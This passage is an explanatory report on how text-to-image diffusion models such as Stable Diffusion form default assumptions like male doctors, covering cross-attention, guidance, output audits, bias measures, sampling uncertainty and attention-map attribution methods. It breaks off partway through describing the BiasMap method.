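# Concept directions and default assumptions inside text-to-image diffusion models

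## How a text-to-image diffusion model turns words into an image

A text-to-image diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image from a written description, called the prompt. It starts with random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image all work this way. These models learn from very large collections of captioned images from the web, and they pick up associations that nobody programmed into them. Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, call these associations implicit assumptions. For example, a model makes roses red and gives a doctor the stereotypical gender unless the prompt specifies otherwise.

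The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify the doctor's gender, age, ethnicity or workplace, but the image has to show something for each. Researchers can study what the model tends to show by generating many images and counting how often each attribute appears. To find where in the model an attribute takes shape, they need the model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training. *What the DAAM* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes how closed weights prevented such work on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen, and how Stability AI then made it possible by releasing Stable Diffusion for anyone to download. Much of the research since then has used Stable Diffusion, which has three parts: a text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers; a denoiser, which removes noise; and an autoencoder, which translates between full-size images and the smaller format in which the denoiser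 works.

### From the prompt to token embeddings

The text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then turns each token into an embedding, which is a vector, or ordered list of numbers. The first versions of Stable Diffusion have room for 77 tokens, with 768 numbers each. "A photo of a doctor" takes up only a few of those places, and the rest are filled with filler tokens.

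The encoder in those versions comes from CLIP, a system that OpenAI trained on about 400 million pairs of images and texts. The textbook *Generative Models* (Lu, 2026) describes how CLIP's two encoders, one for images and one for text, are trained. For a batch of N pairs, CLIP computes how similar each image vector is to each text vector, which gives an N by N table. Training raises the N entries for matching pairs and lowers the others. A text's vector therefore ends up close to the vectors of images that had similar captions. If photographs captioned "doctor" mostly show men, the vector for "doctor" may lean towards men before the image model uses it.

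A word's embedding also depends on the words around it. In "a pack of blue roses", the encoder mixes some of "blue" into the vector for "roses". The vector for "doctor" likewise differs slightly between the underspecified prompt "a photo of a doctor" and the marked prompt "a photo of a female doctor", which names the attribute. Orgad and colleagues base their editing method on this dependence on context.

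Newer systems often replace or supplement CLIP with a language model. *Lens* (2026) presents an image model of the same name that takes its text features from GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters. A separate "Reasoner" rewrites ambiguous requests into detailed prompts before they reach the encoder. *Krea 2 Technical Report* (Lee, 2026) describes a similar expander for underspecified prompts. Such rewriting complicates the study of defaults. If the rewriter turns "a doctor" into "a middle-aged male doctor in a bright clinic", the image model receives a marked prompt, and the assumption comes from the rewriter.

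### From noise to an image

A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels with three colour values per pixel contains 786,432 numbers, most of which record fine texture. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, the work behind Stable Diffusion, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) trained an autoencoder to compress an image into a much smaller grid, called the latent, and to restore it with little visible loss. In Stable Diffusion, the photograph's latent is a grid of 64 by 64 positions with four numbers each, or 16,384 numbers in all, one forty-eighth of the original. Stable Diffusion adds and removes noise in the latent. A few newer models work directly on pixels instead, including the one Chopra and Chopra (2026) present in *Pyramid-JiT*.

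To train the denoiser, one takes a captioned image, compresses it to a latent, and mixes in random noise ε at a randomly chosen strength t. The denoiser receives the noisy latent z_t, the strength t and the encoded caption τ(y), and it has to predict the noise. Training makes the squared error as small as possible on average:

L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε_θ is the denoiser and θ is its weights. The prediction that minimises the squared error is an average over all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one. Only one image fits when the noise is light, but when it is heavy, every image that matches the caption fits, so for attributes the caption leaves unspecified, the average leans towards whatever the training images mostly show.

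Generation runs the process backwards. The program fills a latent with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, the denoiser predicts the noise in it, and the program subtracts part of that prediction. It feeds the slightly cleaner latent back in and repeats; Tang and colleagues, for instance, did this 30 times in their experiments. The autoencoder's decoder then turns the last latent into pixels. Many newer models use the same loop but learn a closely related quantity, the flow, which is the direction in which the latent should move from noise towards an image. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) describes Qwen-Image in terms of flow.

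The random numbers come from a seed, and if the sampler adds no fresh noise, the same seed and prompt always give the same image. Experimenters rely heavily on this. *Strike a POSE* (2026), an audit of gender depiction, treats the image x as a function of the prompt c and the seed s, x = G(c, s). It generates pairs of images from identical noise, using prompts that differ only in the gender word, so any difference between the two images must come from that word.

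### Two designs for the denoiser

The early denoisers are U-Nets. A U-Net shrinks the latent in stages, each with fewer positions but more numbers, or channels, per position, and then enlarges it again. In Lu's example, an input of 256 by 256 positions and 3 channels reaches the middle as a 16 by 16 grid with 128 channels. The middle is called the bottleneck, and researchers call its activations h-space. Skip connections carry detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size, so some information bypasses the bottleneck.

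The network takes in the noise level t through image-processing blocks, which add a vector for t to their activations, and takes in the prompt through attention layers. A typical stage of Stable Diffusion 1 has a processing block, then a self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information, and then a cross-attention layer, where they take in information from the prompt.

Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, replaced the U-Net with a transformer, the design behind language models. Their model cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token and passes the whole sequence through a stack of similar blocks. It never shrinks the latent down to a bottleneck, so a method that depends on the U-Net's bottleneck has to use a different part of the model. Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL use U-Nets, while *Redirecting the Flow* (2026) lists Stable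 Diffusion 3 among the models that moved to transformers. FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image are also transformers.

### Cross-attention, with numbers

Cross-attention decides how much each image position takes from each word. The layer multiplies the vector at every image position by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies every token embedding by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value. The query and the key determine how well position and word match, and the value is what the position receives if they do. With all queries stacked as rows of Q, all keys as rows of K, all values as rows of V, and m numbers in each query and key, Orgad and colleagues write the layer as

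M = softmax(QKᵀ / √m), output = MV

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row. This turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1.

This example uses one image position, in what will become the doctor's face, and three words of the prompt. Let m = 4, so √m = 2, and let the position's query be q = (2, 1, 0, 1). All the numbers in the example are invented.

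| Word | Key | Query · key | Divided by 2 | Weight after softmax | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| photo | (1, 0, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.245 | (2, 0) |
| of | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| doctor | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.665 | (0, 4) |

The weights come from e¹ = 2.72, e⁰ = 1 and e² = 7.39, each divided by their sum, 11.11. The output is the weighted average of the values:

0.245 × (2, 0) + 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (0, 4) ≈ (0.58, 2.75)

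The layer adds a transformed version of this output to the position's existing vector. Two thirds of the output came from the value vector of "doctor", so anything that vector contains, including any lean towards one gender, reaches the face at that strength. A real model does this for all positions at once and repeats it at every denoising step. Each layer uses several sets of matrices (heads), and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 such layers.

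Self-attention uses the same formula, but the keys and values come from the image positions instead of the prompt. At a layer with 16 by 16 positions, the cross-attention matrix M has 256 rows and 77 columns, while the self-attention matrix has 256 rows and 256 columns. Self-attention lets distant parts of a picture stay consistent. If the jaw is starting to look male, the hair and clothing can become male-looking too, even though no word in the prompt specifies it.

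Most current text-to-image transformers merge attention to words and attention among image positions into one operation. *TIDE* (2026) gives the formulas, in which the model computes queries, keys and values with separate matrices for text tokens and image tokens, joins them into one sequence and runs a single attention over it. Each image position then divides a total attention weight of 1 among the words and the other image positions. In Stable Diffusion 1, the keys and values of "doctor" depend only on the text and stay the same at every step. In a joint design, the text tokens also draw on the image, so they change as it forms.

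### Guidance strengthens the prompt

A denoiser that simply follows its training tends to give images that match the prompt loosely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, proposed the usual remedy. During training they sometimes replaced the condition (a class label in their experiments, a caption in text-to-image models) with an empty one, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with and without it. During generation they ran the network both ways and exaggerated the difference:

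ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(z, c) − w · ε_θ(z)

The first prediction uses the condition c, the second does not, and w sets the strength of the guidance. *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025) gives the form that most software uses, which starts from the unconditional prediction and adds s times the difference. The two forms are equivalent when s = 1 + w. Suppose the network predicts 0.5 for one number in the latent with the prompt and 0.3 without it. At s = 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the guided prediction is 0.3 + 7.5 × 0.2 = 1.8, far outside the range of the two original predictions.

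Ho and Salimans found that stronger guidance made individual images better but the set of images less diverse. In the idealised theory behind guidance, diversity falls because guidance multiplies the probability of each image z by p(c|z)^w, where p(c|z) measures how recognisably z belongs to the condition c. The most typical examples therefore gain the most probability.

Guidance could sharpen a default assumption. If a model without guidance draws 70 men and 30 women for every 100 doctors, and draws men and women equally often without a prompt, then an image of a man is 7/3 times as typical of "doctor" as an image of a woman. Guidance at w = 1 multiplies the odds of a man by that ratio, raising them from 7:3 to 49:9, or about 84 percent men. The real effect may differ in size because, as Ho and Salimans point out, the guided prediction does not in general correspond to any actual classifier.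 But the share of men among the generated doctors still depends partly on the guidance strength, which is set separately from the prompt.

### Activations as vectors, and directions among them

As the network runs, each layer produces numbers called activations. A layer's activations for one image form a vector, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Similar images tend to give nearby points. The step from one point to another is also a vector, and it sometimes has a meaning of its own.

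The standard illustration comes from word embeddings, vectors that a program learns for individual words based on which other words appear near them. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to "queen". In a toy version, each word has two numbers, one for royalty and one for maleness. With king = (0.9, 0.9), man = (0.1, 0.9) and woman = (0.1, −0.9), the result is (0.9, −0.9), which is royal and female. The difference between "woman" and "man" acts as a gender direction, and it works on "king" because royalty and gender are in separate parts of the vector. Real embeddings have hundreds of unlabeled numbers, and the separation is never this clean. The usual test excludes the three input words from the possible answers, because "king" itself is often the nearest word to the result.

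The same arithmetic can work on an image model. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) subtracted the activations of a non-smiling face from those of a smiling one. They then made a third face smile by adding a fraction of the difference while the model generated it. The edited activation is h + γv, where h is the original activation, v is the direction and γ is the strength.

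There is reason to expect this to work, though no guarantee, because the later layers respond to patterns in the activations they receive. If activations for female doctors differ from those for male doctors by roughly the same vector each time, adding that vector moves a new image's activations into the region that those layers have learned to turn into women. But when attributes occur together in the training images, the vector combines them. If the female doctors in those images are also younger, adding the vector changes both gender and age.

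### Where an unspecified attribute could come from

The prompt "a photo of a doctor" doesn't specify whether the doctor is a woman, so something else must determine it. The text embedding could already favor a man, if the encoder places "doctor" nearer to "male doctor" than to "female doctor". The starting noise could also affect the result, since some random patterns may suit one kind of face better than another. Or the result could come from the denoiser's weights, which turn the embedding into values, spread a first hint of a face across the image, and use patterns learned from the training data to fill in whatever is missing.

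With the prompt fixed, only the noise differs between images, so the noise determines the gender of each doctor, while the embedding and the weights together determine how often each gender appears. Someone who only generates images and counts the results can change the prompt and the seed, but cannot tell whether a skew comes from the embedding or the weights. Within the denoiser, Orgad and colleagues emphasize the cross-attention matrices that give words their visual meaning, whereas *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) points mainly to the self-attention layers.

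## What a default assumption is and how much of it sampling shows

A default assumption is an attribute that a model supplies when the prompt leaves it open. *Implicit Priors Editing in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Token Adjustment* (2024) describes this as the model filling the gaps in a vague prompt with "default, implicit priors". To test for one, an experimenter needs a prompt and an attribute with at least two possible values, such as the doctor's gender. The model has a default assumption about that attribute if:

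- the wording of the prompt fits more than one value;
- over many random seeds, with all settings fixed, the model draws one value much more often than the others;
- the model does draw the other values when a marked prompt names them.

Sampling estimates p(a | c), the share of seeds s for which the image G(c, s) shows the value a. There is no natural threshold for "much more often", so every study picks a reference, usually equal shares or the shares in the real population. Whether a prompt is open or marked depends on the attribute. "A photo of a female doctor" is marked for gender but open for age, posture and workplace.

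Red roses meet all three conditions. The prompt "a pack of roses" also fits white or yellow flowers, but the model draws red ones, and it draws blue ones on request. Doctors meet the conditions too, though their default is a tendency rather than a fixed value. Orgad and colleagues found that 12 percent of the physicians Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew were women.

"The USA president" is a harder case. Only one person holds the office at any time, but the prompt gives no date, so the model has to assume one. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) shows the same problem with "The British Monarch", for which the unedited model drew the Queen after Charles had succeeded her. That default was correct when most of the training photographs were taken, and it became wrong without any change to the model. Gender is a separate attribute. Every US president so far has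 been a man, so drawing a male president matches the record, but it is still a default assumption because "a female USA president" is a valid marked prompt.

### What a default assumption is not

A default assumption is a pattern in the images a model generates. It may or may not match a factual regularity, which is a pattern in the world, such as a blue daytime sky, and checking whether they agree requires outside data. A default can also match a stereotype, which is a widely held belief about a group of people. Showing doctors as men is a default that matches a stereotype, but showing roses as red is not, because it isn't about people.

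Training-data imbalance is a likely cause of many defaults, but a default and the imbalance behind it can differ in size. Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues recount in *Stable Bias* (2023) that OpenAI filtered explicit images out of DALL-E 2's training data and found that this made the model's bias worse. Guidance can also widen a skew. The imbalance itself is difficult to measure. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025) examines the gender of lawyers drawn by a model trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images, and explains that the captions differ too much from users' prompts to give a simple baseline. The lawyer experiments therefore track only how the gender share changes with the sampling settings. Other experiments in the paper get a known baseline by using models trained on artificial data, such as digits on coloured backgrounds, where the experimenter sets the imbalance.

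A failure to follow the prompt differs from a default assumption because the prompt has named the attribute. In *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) asked Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", and most of the images still showed people with darker skin. This points to entanglement between poverty and skin colour rather than a default assumption. Orgad and colleagues screened for such failures before they tried to change any defaults. They generated 24 images from each marked prompt and required CLIP to recognise the requested attribute in at least 80 percent of them. Of their 147 test cases, 43 failed.

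### What output audits have found

An output audit generates many images, labels them and counts the attributes. Bianchi and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate 100 faces for each of ten occupations. For each gender and race category, they averaged CLIP's vectors for photographs of people who identified themselves that way, then gave each generated face the category with the nearest average. They labelled 99 percent of the generated software developers as white, compared with 56 percent of software developers in the US workforce. They labelled all the generated flight attendants as women, although women are only a slight majority in the real occupation. The team also audited household objects and found similarly strong geographic defaults.

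Luccioni and colleagues wanted to avoid assigning a gender or an ethnicity to invented people. They generated 2,040 images from 68 prompts that named both, and sorted them by visual similarity into 24 clusters. Then they checked which clusters images of 146 professions fell into. In the 20 percent of professions closest to gender balance, women hold 47 percent of US jobs. For these professions, 32 percent of Stable Diffusion 1.4's images fell into clusters typical of prompts with "woman", compared with 23 percent for Stable Diffusion 2 and 6 percent for DALL-E 2.

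Newer models still show a skew toward men. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) generated 8,000 images from four generations of Stable Diffusion, using 20 occupations and five wordings. The share of men was 77 percent in versions 1.5 and 2.1, 81 percent in XL and 70 percent in 3 Medium. Women made up between 1 and 18 percent of the scientists across the models, compared with 48 percent in US labour statistics. The differences between generations are less certain than the overall skew, because Gupta and Brown ran every model at 512 by 512 pixels and the two newer ones were built for larger images.

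Other audits report different results for some of the same models. *BiasIG* (2026) reports fairly balanced sexes but larger racial skews for Stable Diffusion XL and six other models. In *BAFIS* (2026), direct English prompts gave about 70 percent male faces from Playground v2.5 but nearly equal shares from FLUX.1-dev. Direct German prompts raised Playground's male share above 80 percent. The German result is harder to interpret because a masculine noun such as "Arzt" can mean any doctor or specifically a male one, so the prompt itself may partly specify a man. The audits used different prompts, and a model's overall "gender bias" depends heavily on which prompts go into the average.

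*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, early 2026) shows the effect of wording most clearly. It audited two commercial systems, Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image (also called Nano Banana) and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. Balestri gave each system four short prompts, all ending in "photorealistic", and generated 400 images per prompt. The table shows the percentage of images that the face-analysis program DeepFace labelled as men.

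| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |

The two systems have opposite defaults for "a human being", but changing the prompt to "someone" reverses GPT Image 1.5's default. An auditor who tried only "someone" would have concluded that both systems favour women.

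DeepFace labelled about 96 percent of the people in both systems' images as white. Balestri also measured skin tone by correcting the colours using the background, isolating the skin of the face, and matching its main colours to the six types of the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very pale (I) to very dark (VI). For "a person", 71 percent of Gemini's images were type III or darker, compared with 6 percent of GPT's. The race labels alone would not have shown this difference. Some of it may be due to make-up, since both systems tended to give women blush and warm tones, and Gemini drew far more women.

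Models can also have defaults for attributes that earlier audits rarely scored, such as attractiveness. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) audited 27 systems, including GPT Image 2, Nano Banana Pro and Midjourney v8, with prompts that never mentioned looks. In the study, 550 people rated a sample of the generated faces alongside photographs of real people. For all 23 systems with enough rated images, they rated the generated faces as more attractive than the real ones, by 0.34 to 2.06 points on a seven-point scale.

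Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Strike a POSE*, studied the defaults that remain when the prompt specifies gender. Counting men and women in these images shows only that the model followed the prompt. But in their paired images, the man tends to do the job while the woman poses for the camera. This gap in posture appeared only when the prompt named an occupation, and it was wider for occupations with few women. The prompt "a woman firefighter" doesn't specify posture, and the model has a default for that too.

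### What a closed service hides

Outsiders can audit a commercial service because an audit needs only prompts and images. They can't do much else without the weights. The service may also rewrite their prompts, and if it quietly adds "woman" to half of the requests for doctors, the images will look balanced even if the model still draws men whenever a prompt leaves gender open.

This problem affected the early audits of DALL-E 2. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make the people in its images more diverse, and many observers suspected that it added words to users' prompts. Luccioni and colleagues could neither confirm this nor control for it, and they couldn't be sure that the model stayed the same from one day to the next. They found DALL-E 2 the least diverse of the three systems they tested. Bianchi and colleagues, however, saw a range of skin tones and both genders in its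 pictures of occupations, and credited OpenAI's safeguards. The two teams may have used versions of the service that handled diversity differently, but neither could check.

It is also unclear which part of Gemini makes it generate more women than men. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male skew in its training data, but a prompt rewriter or the data themselves could produce the same counts. An audit of a closed service measures the default that users encounter from the service as a whole, but doesn't show which part produces it.

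### Putting a number on a skew

Two measures are common. The risk difference is the gap between the shares of two groups:

RD = |p(man) − p(woman)|

Fairness discrepancy, or FD, is the straight-line distance between the observed shares p and a reference r:

FD = √( Σ (p(a) − r(a))² ), summed over all values a of the attribute

Suppose 10 percent of the doctors a model draws are women and 90 percent are men. The risk difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. With equal shares as the reference, FD is √(0.4² + 0.4²) = √0.32 ≈ 0.57. The two measures give different values for the same images, so a value of 0.6 is hard to interpret unless the study specifies the measure. Orgad and colleagues divide the distance between the percentage of women and 50 by 50, which here gives 40/50 = 0.8, the same as the risk difference.

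FD also works for attributes with more than two groups, but its maximum rises with the number of groups. A model that draws only one group scores 0.71 if there are two groups and 0.87 if there are four, so FD scores for gender and race are not directly comparable.

The choice of reference can change both the direction and the size of a measured bias. In Gupta and Brown's data, the three older versions of Stable Diffusion drew women as 12 to 20 percent of pilots, which is far below half but above the 9 percent in the US workforce. Stable Diffusion XL drew women as 31 percent of hair stylists, which gives an FD of 0.27 when compared with equal shares and 0.86 when compared with the real figure of 92 percent.

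Both measures can also be above zero by chance. With 40 images, a model that draws men and women equally often has an average risk difference of about 0.13, because a sample rarely splits exactly in half. Orgad and colleagues' control, in which the prompt named a randomly chosen gender, scored 0.14. Small differences between two models' scores may therefore be due to chance.

### How much a count can rule out

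Suppose an auditor generates 30 images of plumbers and sees no women. The model might never draw a plumber as a woman, but if it did so 11.6 percent of the time, it would still draw 30 men in a row with probability 0.884³⁰, or about 2.5 percent. The usual 95 percent confidence interval includes every rate that gives this result at least a 2.5 percent chance, so the true rate could be as high as about 12 percent. For one woman in 60 images, the interval runs from 0.04 percent to about 9 percent.

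Gupta and Brown generated 20 images of construction workers with GPT-image-1, an older OpenAI model, and all 20 showed men. Women could still appear in as many as 17 percent of the model's images for this prompt. To lower that upper limit to 1 percent, an auditor would need about 370 images, all without women, for this one prompt and attribute.

Estimating rates near one half also takes large samples. The margin of error is about 22 percentage points with 20 images, 10 points with 100 and 5 points with 400. These margins assume independent images. Gupta and Brown's 100 images per occupation and model came from 20 seeds, reused across five wordings, so the uncertainty could be larger.

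Noise can also look like sensitivity to wording. Gupta and Brown measured how much the share of men varied across their five wordings, and found a typical spread of 10 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13 for 3 Medium. With 20 independent images per wording, a model that drew 76 percent men under every wording would show a spread of about 9 points by chance alone. Orgad and colleagues' results for designers show the effect of wording more clearly. Women made up 76 percent of the images for "a painting of a designer" and 16 percent for "a designer laughing", a difference far too large to be chance. The share across all the test prompts for designers was 52 percent, even though individual prompts had strong defaults in opposite directions.

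### Errors in the labels

Most large audits use software to label the images, and it makes mistakes. Gupta and Brown checked DeepFace by hand on 50 images and disagreed with it on two. With so few images, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent. If the software mislabels 4 percent of men as women, a model that only draws men will appear to draw women 4 percent of the time. Orgad and colleagues, using CLIP, reported that same share of women for "A photo of a CEO". Labeling errors are less likely to explain the overall skew in Gupta and Brown's audit, which found 76 percent men. To get that result from a balanced set of images, DeepFace would have had to mislabel more than half of the women, even if it mislabeled none of the men.

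Errors that depend on gender distort an audit more. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had a version of CLIP sort real photographs into 42 occupations. It recognised only 13.4 percent of the female doctors as doctors and labelled 78.2 percent as nurses. For the male doctors, the figures were 37.2 percent and 39.4 percent. If an auditor used this classifier to discard images that don't show a doctor, a generated set of 30 female and 70 male doctors would shrink, at these rates, to about 4 women and 26 men. The measured share of women would be 13 percent instead of 30 percent. CLIP is also the text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, so a CLIP classifier used to audit those models may have some of the same biases they do.

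Two automatic measures can disagree about the same images. DeepFace labelled 38 of Balestri's 1,600 GPT images as showing Black people, but his colour measurements put only about four images darker than type III on the skin scale. Either DeepFace mislabelled some of those people, or the measured tones were too light, or the system drew Black people with light skin.

Alvero and colleagues compared automatic attractiveness scorers with human raters. From Midjourney v6 to v8, the gap in attractiveness between generated and real faces shrank in the scorers' ratings but grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points in the human ratings. To account for racial bias in the scorers, the team also ran them on photographs of real people. Their main scorer, trained on ratings from observers in China, rated white faces above Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations in photographs and by 0.61 in generated images. The scorer's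 bias might explain the gap in the photographs, but it can't easily explain why the gap was so much larger in the generated images.

### The argument for looking inside the model

The case for opening the model rests on four premises:

1. An output audit covers only the prompts that someone tried and the attributes that someone scored.
2. The model's internal states hold further information about its default assumptions.
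3. The model uses that information when it makes an image.
4. The information predicts what the model will draw for prompts that nobody has tried.

If all four claims are true, methods that look inside the model can reveal default assumptions that audits expose only in part. Existing audits support the claim that their coverage is limited. The prompt "someone" produced the opposite of the default that "a human being" had suggested, and researchers counted gender and race while largely leaving posture and attractiveness unmeasured. But limited coverage alone is no reason to look inside the model. Alvero and colleagues and Chakraborty and colleagues found their new defaults in finished images, so a better audit can close a gap once somebody has thought of the attribute.

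Another objection is that, in principle, finding a model's defaults doesn't require examining its internal states. This report defines a default assumption by what the model draws, so anyone who could generate images for every prompt and seed, and label them without error, would know every default the model has.

Sampling becomes impractical as prompts vary in more ways. Generating 400 images for each of ten wordings for 146 professions would take one graphics processor about 20 days at three seconds per image, which is feasible. Combining every prompt with each of 20 settings and ten moods would increase the time to about 11 years. With a closed service, the auditor also pays for every image, and the model may change before the work is finished.

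Even a complete list of a model's defaults wouldn't show whether each one comes from the text encoder or the denoiser, which anyone repairing the model needs to know. If two models both drew 90 percent male doctors, one because of its encoder and the other because of its denoiser, repairing the encoder would help only the first.

The other three premises need evidence from inside the model, and each could turn out to be false. A classifier might detect gender in activations that later layers don't use. A direction that turns male doctors into female ones might not change the gender of plumbers. Testing a prediction about an untried prompt still requires generating images and counting how many match it.

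## Tracing parts of an image to words of the prompt

The program that runs an image model normally discards the cross-attention weights after use, but they are easy to save. For "a photo of a doctor", the saved weights show which parts of the picture drew on the word "doctor", such as the face or the white coat. Researchers have extended this method to words that aren't in the prompt, such as "gender". One team has used it to argue that a model can generate men and women equally often and still have an internal gender bias.

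### Maps for words in the prompt

Tang and colleagues wanted to know which parts of an image each word influences most. Two standard approaches didn't suit diffusion models. Gradient methods, which calculate how a tiny change in the input would alter the output, would have needed a separate pass back through the network for every pixel at every step. Changing the prompt slightly and comparing the results didn't work either, because even minor changes gave very different images. The team turned to attention weights instead, and called the result diffusion attentive attribution maps, or DAAM. The method has four steps:

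1. While the model generates the image, save the attention weight of the chosen word at every image position, for every cross-attention layer, every head and every denoising step.
2. Enlarge each of these small maps to the size of the image, filling in the gaps smoothly.
3. Add up all the enlarged maps to get one heat map for the word.
4. To get a region with a sharp edge, keep only the positions whose total is at least a fraction τ of the highest total.

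Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, so a run of 30 steps gives 3,840 small maps for each word. If their sum peaks at 900 and τ is 0.4, the region is all positions where the sum is at least 360.

To test the maps, Tang and colleagues compared them with hand-drawn outlines. They used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to generate 100 images from captions in COCO, a standard collection of annotated photographs, and another 100 from captions in which they had randomly swapped nouns. The second set tested whether the maps still worked for strange scenes. They scored each map by intersection over union (IoU), the area covered by both the map and the outline divided by the area covered by at least one of them. If an outline covers 100 squares, the map covers 120 and they share 80, the IoU is 80/140, or 0.57.

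With τ at 0.4, DAAM's average IoU was between 0.58 and 0.65, depending on the set of prompts and which nouns were counted. Marking the whole image as the object would have scored about 0.2. Three systems trained on hand-drawn outlines of COCO's 80 object types scored 0.76 to 0.84 on those types, but far worse than DAAM on nouns in general. CLIPSeg, which was trained on a different set of outlines and accepts any description, beat DAAM on both groups of nouns. Scores were only slightly lower for the noun-swapped captions than for ordinary ones.

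Outlines can be used to check the map for "dog" but not for "running", so the team also asked people to rate maps for other kinds of words. They took 200 words from each of 14 parts of speech, and three people rated how well each highlighted area reflected its word. After the team removed words that raters found too abstract, such as "the", six parts of speech had enough ratings. Maps for nouns, verbs and adjectives scored close to "good", while maps for numerals and adverbs scored nearer to "fair". The raters could judge whether a map looked plausible, but not whether the image would have been different without the word.

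In a phrase such as "a rusty shovel", the adjective's map usually spreads well beyond the noun's, even though the adjective describes only the shovel. On average, the adjective's map covered 78 percent of the noun's, while the noun's covered 62 percent of the adjective's. To test whether this spread affected the image, Tang and colleagues generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replaced "rusty" with "metallic" or "wooden", holding all the cross-attention weights at their original values to keep the layout the same. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden", although the prompt applied neither word to the shed.

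Similar objects also interfere with each other. When a prompt named two objects of the same kind, such as "a giraffe and a zebra", the model drew both 52 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for dissimilar pairs. The two words' maps overlapped by 0.47 for similar pairs and 0.23 for dissimilar ones, and the model failed much more often when the overlap was high. The later work on gender and professions builds on this link between overlapping maps and confused concepts. But overlap is also common when nothing has gone wrong. In ordinary captions, even grammatically unrelated pairs of words had an average overlap of 0.475.

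### Maps for words the prompt leaves out

DAAM can only map words in the prompt, so it can't trace most default assumptions. "A photo of a doctor" has no word for gender, so there are no saved weights for it. Adding "male" would provide some, but the prompt would then specify the gender, which would no longer be a default assumption.

*Open-Vocabulary Attention Maps with Token Optimization for Semantic Segmentation in Diffusion Models* (Marcos-Manchón, Alcover-Couso and colleagues, 2024) introduces OVAM, a method that can make maps for words that aren't in the prompt. It uses a second text, the attribution prompt, which plays no part in making the image. The model generates the image from the original prompt, and the program saves the queries of the image positions. The text encoder then processes the attribution prompt, and each layer's key matrix turns the result into keys. Comparing these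 keys with the saved queries gives attention weights for the new words, which the program adds up as in DAAM. For an image of a monkey in a hat, OVAM can produce a map for "mouth" even if the prompt doesn't contain that word. If the two prompts are identical, OVAM gives the same map as DAAM.

For ordinary objects, a word doesn't need to be in the prompt for its map to be accurate. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues tested this on images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from 1,100 COCO captions, each about an object from one of 20 categories. Some captions named the category, while others used a synonym or only implied it. The maps' average IoU with hand-drawn outlines was 0.583 when the caption included the name and 0.584 when it didn't.

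The map for "person" was much less accurate, though, with an IoU of 0.20, compared with 0.85 for "bus" and 0.77 for "cow". Adjusting the word's embedding until its map fitted a single hand-drawn outline raised the figure to 0.61 and took less than a minute. This fix is hard to apply to gender, because someone would first have to decide which parts of the picture indicate it, such as hair, jaw or clothing, and that is what the map is supposed to show.

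Every word also gets a map, even if it has nothing to do with the picture. The softmax makes the weights at each position add up to 1 across the tokens of the attribution prompt, so "gender" always receives some weight, and more at some positions than at others. A threshold set relative to the highest value, or one that keeps a fixed share of the pixels, will always mark a region. The existence of a map for "gender" is therefore not evidence that the model used a concept of gender to generate the image.

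### BiasMap and the overlap between gender and profession

In *BIASMAP*, Chakraborty, Faklaris and colleagues (2025) used OVAM to look for bias in Stable Diffusion 1.5. They generated 100 images for each of 20 occupations with the prompt "A photo of the face of a [profession]". Their attribution prompt added "gender" or "race" to the end. For each image, they made one map for the profession and one for "gender", kept the 30 percent of pixels with the highest values in each, and calculated the IoU of the two regions. They interpreted high overlap as entanglement, meaning that the model ties gender to the profession. They also used CLIP to label the gender of each generated person and calculated the risk difference.

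They then compared several ways of reducing bias. Fair Diffusion, as they describe it, alternates gender words in the prompt. ITI-GEN guides the model with reference images, and a third method edits activations in h-space. Their own method, BiasMap, tries to separate the two maps while the image forms. At each step it calculates a smooth version of the overlap, E, and works out how to change the latent z to reduce it. It adds this to the predicted noise:

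ε̂ = ε_guided + λ √(1 − ᾱ) ∇E(z)

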